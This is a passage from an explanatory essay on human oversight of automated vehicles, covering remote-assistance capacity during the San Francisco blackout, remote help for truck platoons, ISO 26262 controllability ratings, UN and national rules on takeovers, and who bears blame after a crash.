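Now suppose every vehicle starts needing help after each 10 minutes of driving. If none of them had to wait, they would send 18,000 requests an hour, more than twice what the assistants can handle. The queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting vehicle sends no new requests. But with 8,400 answers an hour for 3,000 vehicles, each vehicle would get an answer only once every 21 minutes, after 10 minutes of driving and 11 of waiting. About 1,600 vehicles, more than half of the fleet, would be waiting for help at any moment.

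Doubling the staff would reduce the wait to about a minute. But on an ordinary day, more than 100 of the 140 assistants would have nothing to do.

### The San Francisco blackout

Something like this happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. But the software sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited at the junction for the answer.

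Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars operated without notable problems at first. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers began to arrive late. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Together they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car met the commission's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

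The cars handled most junctions successfully. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But even a small share of failures can cause serious trouble when cars stop in the road. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. (SFCTA also gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which appears to count stops rather than cars.)

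The blackout overwhelmed the assistants because it created the same problem for hundreds of cars at once. Shared assistants, like backup computers that run the same software, are vulnerable to a single cause of failure. The blackout knocked out traffic lights, caused traffic jams, and cut power at some of Waymo's own facilities. The surge in requests also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters, who needed it more than usual that day.

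In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that if the blackout had also disabled the mobile networks, the cars could not have received any remote help. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive can then waste time, because a car may get permission to go while the one in front of it is still waiting.

Smith's account also challenges the companies' argument that their vehicles are always responsible for safety. A car that keeps moving safely while it waits for a human answer, or reaches a minimal risk condition, fits the definition of Level 4. He argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, may belong at Level 3. Such a car needs a prompt answer to stop being a hazard.

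Tesla (2026) used the blackout to criticise its competitor, telling the commission that its own ride-hailing cars in the city had completed every trip without interruption. But those cars had Level 2 systems and a driver in each car, so nobody had to wait in a queue for remote help. The comparison shows an advantage of having one human per car, an expense that robotaxis are supposed to eliminate.

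Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalled cars did not appear to have a software fault, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings of George Mason University thinks it shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Smart Cities Dive reports that Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, wants regulators to make companies rehearse emergencies in simulations. A rehearsal could show how many simultaneous requests the staff can handle, which Waymo seems to have discovered during the blackout.

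Waymo has since added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but the software then has to be right at more junctions without human confirmation. These changes also help only with blackouts, so a flood or an earthquake could still produce a surge of requests that they don't reduce.

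### Stopped cars still cause trouble

Even when a remote assistant is available, their advice can't always get a stopped car moving. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2025, a Waymo car failed to get past slow traffic near a fire on Interstate 280, despite remote assistance. About 30 minutes after a call for help, a highway patrol officer drove the car to a car park. The article reports at least six cases in which police officers or firefighters had to move a Waymo car during an emergency. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo agreed with San Francisco officials that it relied too much on them for this.

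A stopped car can also be in danger itself. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reports that a Waymo car in San Diego stopped on railway tracks as the barriers came down. Its two passengers got out, and the empty car then reversed through a barrier. The article doesn't mention whether a remote assistant was involved. A remote assistant's answer that takes several seconds is fast enough on a blocked side street but could be too slow on a railway crossing.

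According to the same article, California had barred Waymo a week earlier from driving on motorways without a human, partly because its cars had entered construction zones and tried to get around a police roadblock. An assistant's judgement could help in these situations, but only if the software requests it in time.

A larger fleet will probably meet more unusual situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo was deploying cars in 15 American cities by August, and that they kept meeting situations they had no script for. Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo expects better software to keep reducing the number of requests per mile. Whether 70 assistants would be enough for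 a larger fleet depends on whether the software improves faster than the fleet grows.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes Senator Markey's concern that remote staff, some of them overseas, could create safety, security and privacy risks. In March, his office announced that he would soon introduce a bill covering where these staff are located, their qualifications and communication delays.

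### Remote help for a platoon

A remote supervisor couldn't brake in time for a truck travelling 10 m behind another at 80 km/h. If the truck in front brakes hard, the one behind has only 0.45 s to start braking. With Waymo's delay of 150 ms each way from its American centres, sending a picture and returning a command would take 0.3 s, leaving 0.15 s for the supervisor to respond and the brakes to take hold. From the Philippines, the round trip would take 0.5 s, so even an instant response would arrive too late.

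A gap of 33 m gives the truck 1.5 s, and the same connection from the United States would reduce that to 1.2 s. A remote driver who was watching that truck and expecting trouble might just react in time, but one supporting 40 trucks would probably still be opening the right video when the time ran out.

Platoons would also produce requests for help in groups. If a car cuts in and separates three driverless trucks from their leader, all three may need help at once. If a storm or radio interference disrupts messages between the trucks, it may also affect their link to the remote desk. A platoon company could keep more assistants on duty than its trucks usually need, but extra staff wouldn't help if the link failed.

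Remote staff are more useful once the trucks are in a safe state. Suppose a truck loses its radio link while cruising, and its automation widens the gap to 33 m. A remote assistant could then decide whether the truck should continue to the next depot or leave the motorway, and could call a mechanic. The assistant could also warn other platoons about a fault that may affect them. None of this has to happen within seconds, provided the truck can drive safely in the meantime.

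Remote driving could help with a truck that has stopped in a live lane, if its steering and brakes still work. At 2 mph, moving it 20 m onto the hard shoulder would take about 22 s. A delay of 0.3 s matters little at that speed, but the traffic behind still has to avoid the truck until it is out of the lane.

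## What do safety standards and laws assume about the human?

Engineers have to decide early in a design how much to expect of a driver or remote supervisor, because the main safety standard for vehicle electronics bases its requirements for the machine on that decision. If they expect too much and a truck crashes, the law determines who is responsible.

### How ISO 26262 counts on the driver

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety, which means protection against harm from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles*, the part that deals with the earliest stage of design, applies to all series-production road vehicles except mopeds, so it includes trucks. Engineers imagine a fault in a particular driving situation and rate it on three scales:

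- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that are likely to kill or may do so).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in that situation. E4 usually means more than 10% of its operating time.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes how likely the driver, or anyone else involved, is to avoid the harm.

Together, the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ranges from A to D, the most demanding. If no rating is 0, a sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management.

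Suppose a following truck's automatic brakes might fail to respond when the leader brakes hard. A collision between loaded trucks can kill, so the severity is S3. If the truck spends most of its working day in a platoon, an analyst might choose E4 for exposure, though counting only the moments of hard braking would give a lower exposure and a lower level. With S3 and E4, the level depends entirely on what the analyst believes about the driver.

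| Controllability | People who can usually avoid harm | Level for S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* gives the same 90% limit for C2 and says that a rating requires many assumptions even with the standard's guidance, including that the driver is fit to drive, has the right training and takes due care. Analysts also have to consider foreseeable misuse, but a driver who has gradually stopped watching after an hour behind a trailer doesn't clearly count as either a careful driver or one misusing the system.

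Moving from C3 to C1 greatly loosens the requirements on the machine. The standard's suggested limit for dangerous random hardware failures is one per 100 million hours at level D, but one per 10 million hours at level B. According to EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work*, the standard highly recommends software analysis as part of testing at level D and leaves it optional at the other levels.

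### What class does a 10 m gap deserve?

Participants in the Linz simulator experiment avoided collisions far less often than C1 requires. Across the three braking strengths, they avoided a collision in 78% of trials without the display and 61% with it. Even in the best condition, they avoided only 82% of collisions (41 of 50). All these figures fall in C3, which would put the brake fault described above at level D.

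A simulator can't determine the rating, because the lack of danger may slow people's reactions and repeated trials may speed them up. Many participants had probably widened the gap before the leader braked. The class limits are also based on harm, and a light bump between two trucks might injure nobody. With only 50 trials, the best condition is barely compatible with a true success rate of 90%, the minimum for C2. But C1 would require no more than one harmful outcome in 100, and about one trial in five ended in a collision even without the display.

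The results for attentive drivers at longer gaps don't clearly justify C1 either. In the Safe-D experiment, attentive drivers at a 29 m gap avoided a crash in about 96% of drives, a rate that would fit C2.

The earlier formula for uncaught failures, $r = \lambda(1-p)$, shows how much more harm an optimistic rating can allow. Suppose the hardware just meets the limit for level B, and each failure happens when the leader is braking. If 99% of drivers avoid harm, harm occurs once in a billion hours. If only 78% do, it occurs once in about 45 million hours, which is 22 times as often. Hardware built to level D would reduce that to once in about 450 million hours. The mistake is easy to miss because the engineers have correctly followed every step of the standard for the class they chose.

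*Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper on the website of the electric motor maker Protean Electric, identifies controllability as the critical factor in the rating and finds it unclear how to build evidence for a particular class. ISO 26262's guidance accepts a test in which 20 people all cope as support for C2. If everyone in a test of $n$ people succeeds, the lowest success rate $p$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

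$$p^n = 0.05.$$

For 20 people, $p$ is about 86%, slightly below the 90% that C2 requires. Demonstrating the 99% required for C1 in the same way would take 299 people with no failures. According to the guidance, such a test may not be feasible, so a C1 rating usually rests on expert judgement.

Truck makers have less guidance than car makers on classifying hazards. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) gives a method and worked results for systems that control a vehicle's motion, but only for passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. A loaded truck often weighs more than ten times as much.

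ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers cases where a system works as built but misinterprets what is on the road, like the Tesla that failed to recognise a crossing truck. For both kinds of failure, the question is whether a human would notice in time.

### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157, the first international regulation for Level 3 cars, assumes much less about the driver. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which keep a car in its lane and control its speed without supervision. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021 (United Nations treaty record, 2020). It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes, according to *UN R157* (2022) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

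When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's name for a take-over request. If the need is foreseeable, as at the end of a motorway, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. For an unexpected event or a failure, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The demand must become more insistent within 4 s. The car must also switch off any film or game on its own screens, according to the regulation's introduction, reproduced by MarkLines.

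If the driver doesn't respond to the demand to take over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It normally may not start this manoeuvre until 10 s after the demand. The 10-second rule therefore sets how long the car must keep driving while it waits, without assuming that every driver will be ready by then. This is wise, because the slowest truck drivers in the TNO experiments took longer than 10 s.

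At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m in 10 s. If it then slows at 4 m/s², the normal limit for this manoeuvre, it needs another 9 s and 163 m to stop. Its sensors, steering and brakes therefore have to keep it safe for about 19 s and more than half a kilometre after the first takeover request.

A sudden platoon fault may remove that protection. At a 10 m gap, a 10 s wait is useful only if the automation can still brake. Regulation 157 allows an immediate minimal risk manoeuvre after a severe failure. But if the leader braked at 6 m/s² from 80 km/h, the truck behind would need 21 m more to stop, about twice the gap, even if it began slowing at 4 m/s² at the same instant.

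For such emergencies, the regulation instead requires the system to brake harder than 4 m/s² when a collision is imminent, without waiting for the driver. It also requires a longer gap. In the original text on Lexploria, the minimum following distance is speed multiplied by a minimum time gap. At 60 km/h the time gap is 1.6 s, so the car must stay about 27 m behind the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle brakes as hard as it can from this distance, the automated car must avoid hitting it.

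The rules for Level 2 cars give the human much more responsibility. Under the UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, reproduced by EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible because the system doesn't take over the driving completely. A platoon that automates less of the driving can therefore place a heavier legal duty on its drivers.

### The new global rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They consist of two nearly identical texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries under the first text recognise one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the second, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition.

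As of December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that it would enter into force in about a month, but a UN official told AFP that he expected this in January 2027. The later date is more plausible, since Regulation 157 also took about seven months from adoption to entry into force.

The proposal for Regulation 185 could matter for platoons because it covers trucks and buses as well as cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) and monitoring once the vehicles are on the road. WAM reports that the automated system has to drive at least as well as a competent human. In a platoon, the fair comparison is with a human who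 keeps a normal distance, because a competent human driving 10 m behind another truck would crash in many emergencies.

The new UN rules distinguish automated features that rely on a "fallback user" from those that don't, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. Both kinds need a way to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a safer state, normally a stop. Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs lists stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space as possible outcomes. An April 2026 proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), left one explanation out of the guidance because the experts had not fully explored how the two kinds of feature would differ in reaching that state.

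Rules for handovers with too little time are still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs lists a series of change requests that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted for a meeting in Sydney in October 2026. One would require a vehicle with a fallback user to bring itself to a safer state if the time is too short, so that control doesn't pass to someone unprepared. Another would require the vehicle to end a handover and do the same if the person is not suitably engaged when the time runs out. A third would let the automation take back some control if the handover is making the vehicle unsafe.

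These requests fit the experimental evidence well. The TNO driver pressed the button and then hit the truck ahead, which shows why a vehicle shouldn't treat a first response as proof of readiness. But they are still only requests. The group that will consider amendments scheduled its first session for 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

The group's list also includes remote staff. A British paper for the Sydney meeting separates remote assistance from remote driving and suggests that new requirements might cover what a vehicle does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The San Francisco blackout showed why this situation matters. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on remote assistance.

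### Britain's user in charge

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A platoon that needs its following drivers to watch and be ready to brake therefore doesn't count as self-driving, however rarely they have to act.

If a vehicle passes that test, the government can authorise it with or without a "user in charge", a person in the vehicle who is in a position to take control but is not driving. This person doesn't have to watch the road and is generally immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the vehicle drives itself. Instead, a company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives and can face fines or lose its authorisation.

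The user in charge must be fit and licensed to drive, and the immunity does not cover responsibilities such as insurance and seat belts. After a transition demand, the immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out. The person then has a driver's legal responsibilities again, even if they have not touched the controls.

That last limit could be harsh on someone who has fallen ill or failed to wake up. The Act softens it by requiring that the person can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and take over. The vehicle must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, and must be able to deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. A half-second warning could hardly meet those conditions, so an authorised platoon would need a machine to handle a sudden fault. The government has been aiming to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

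### Germany's drivers and technical supervisors

Germany's Road Traffic Act lets the driver of a Level 3 car turn away from the road, but the driver must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system issues a takeover request. The driver must also take over if obvious circumstances show that the system is no longer working within its limits. This second duty provides some protection if the system fails without issuing a request, but it assumes that a driver who is allowed to look away will still notice those circumstances.

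German civil law defines "without delay" as without culpable delay, which allows the time a person reasonably needs. If courts read the traffic rule the same way, a driver would not breach it merely by needing longer than a platoon's 0.45 s.

For vehicles without a driver, a 2021 amendment created the technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres remotely. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. If the vehicle can't continue by itself, it proposes a manoeuvre and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The vehicle must reject any manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the radio link fails. The supervisor then has to contact any passengers and take any steps needed for traffic safety. This resembles the remote assistance that American robotaxi companies describe, with the vehicle as its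 own fallback.

Since December 2025, a separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving for a five-year trial period. A remote driver has the duties of an ordinary driver, but the vehicle must still reach a minimal risk condition if the connection breaks. The ordinance therefore relies on the human for normal driving but not for handling a lost connection.

Britain and Germany have both adopted the principle that a vehicle without a driver must keep itself safe until a human can help. They differ most on what a person behind the wheel of an automated vehicle must do. In Britain, the "user in charge" can wait for a request to take over, but in Germany the driver must also respond to an obvious problem without being asked.

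### Who gets the blame?

Legal rules that assign responsibility fairly in principle can still produce unfair results after a crash. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even when that person had little control over what happened. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, she argues, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

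Elish starts from the fact that automation divides control. Designers, managers and software all shape what happens, but courts and newspapers are used to looking for a pilot or driver to hold responsible. One of her main cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish thinks public accounts gave too little weight to how automation had affected their practice and their understanding of the situation. Her reasoning extends Bainbridge's, because operators whom automation has left badly prepared may also be blamed for their lack of preparation.

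Supporters of holding the operator responsible reply that a clear duty makes people careful. If no human is responsible for watching the road, they argue, a test operator has little reason to watch it, and a company could blame every crash on the complexity of its system. The Tempe crash partly supports this argument, since the operator could probably have prevented it by watching the road instead of her phone. Punishing that choice might deter other operators from doing the same.

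But the Tempe crash also supports Elish's argument, because only the operator faced criminal charges even though Uber had removed safeguards such as the second operator. Her conviction couldn't give another company a reason to keep two operators. Uber did change its practices after the crash, so a company can respond to publicity and regulators even if nobody prosecutes it. The case is therefore weaker evidence that blaming the operator lets the company escape all consequences.

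Deterrence works only on people who can act differently. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In Tempe, both the operator and Uber could have avoided the crash at little cost.

By contrast, a platoon driver has only half a second to react if the radio link fails silently and the leader brakes hard. Even the drivers in the Japanese test, who were waiting for the brake lights, took longer than that on average. A legal duty to brake in time would have no deterrent effect, because the threat of prison wouldn't make drivers react faster. Blaming the driver for braking too late would be a clear example of Elish's crumple zone.

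A court might well acquit the driver of reacting too slowly, since criminal law usually requires some fault. But a prosecutor could ask why the driver was following at 10 m. German traffic law requires trucks over 3.5 tonnes to stay at least 50 m behind the vehicle ahead when they travel faster than 50 km/h on a motorway. Unless a platoon has an exemption, its driver could be at fault even before the system fails. However, the manufacturer designed the system for a 10 m gap, and the freight company probably told the driver to use it. They could have chosen a longer gap or fitted independent automatic braking, so the deterrence argument supports holding them responsible.

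The answer changes if the system announced the lost link five minutes earlier and the driver ignored the warning. The driver then had plenty of time to drop back, and a duty to do so could prevent crashes. So could duties not to start a shift exhausted or cover the camera that monitors attention. A sensible rule would hold drivers to duties like these and make the companies that designed and operate the platoon responsible for emergencies that give the driver only half a second to react.

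To tell the two cases apart, a court would need a record of when the fault began, when the alarm sounded and when the driver braked. The new UN rules require automated vehicles to store safety data, but they don't apply to driver assistance. A truck with an assistance system may have an ordinary event data recorder, which covers only a short time around a crash and could miss a link that failed an hour before. Drivers using assistance systems, who have the heaviest legal duty, may therefore have the least evidence that they could not have fulfilled it.
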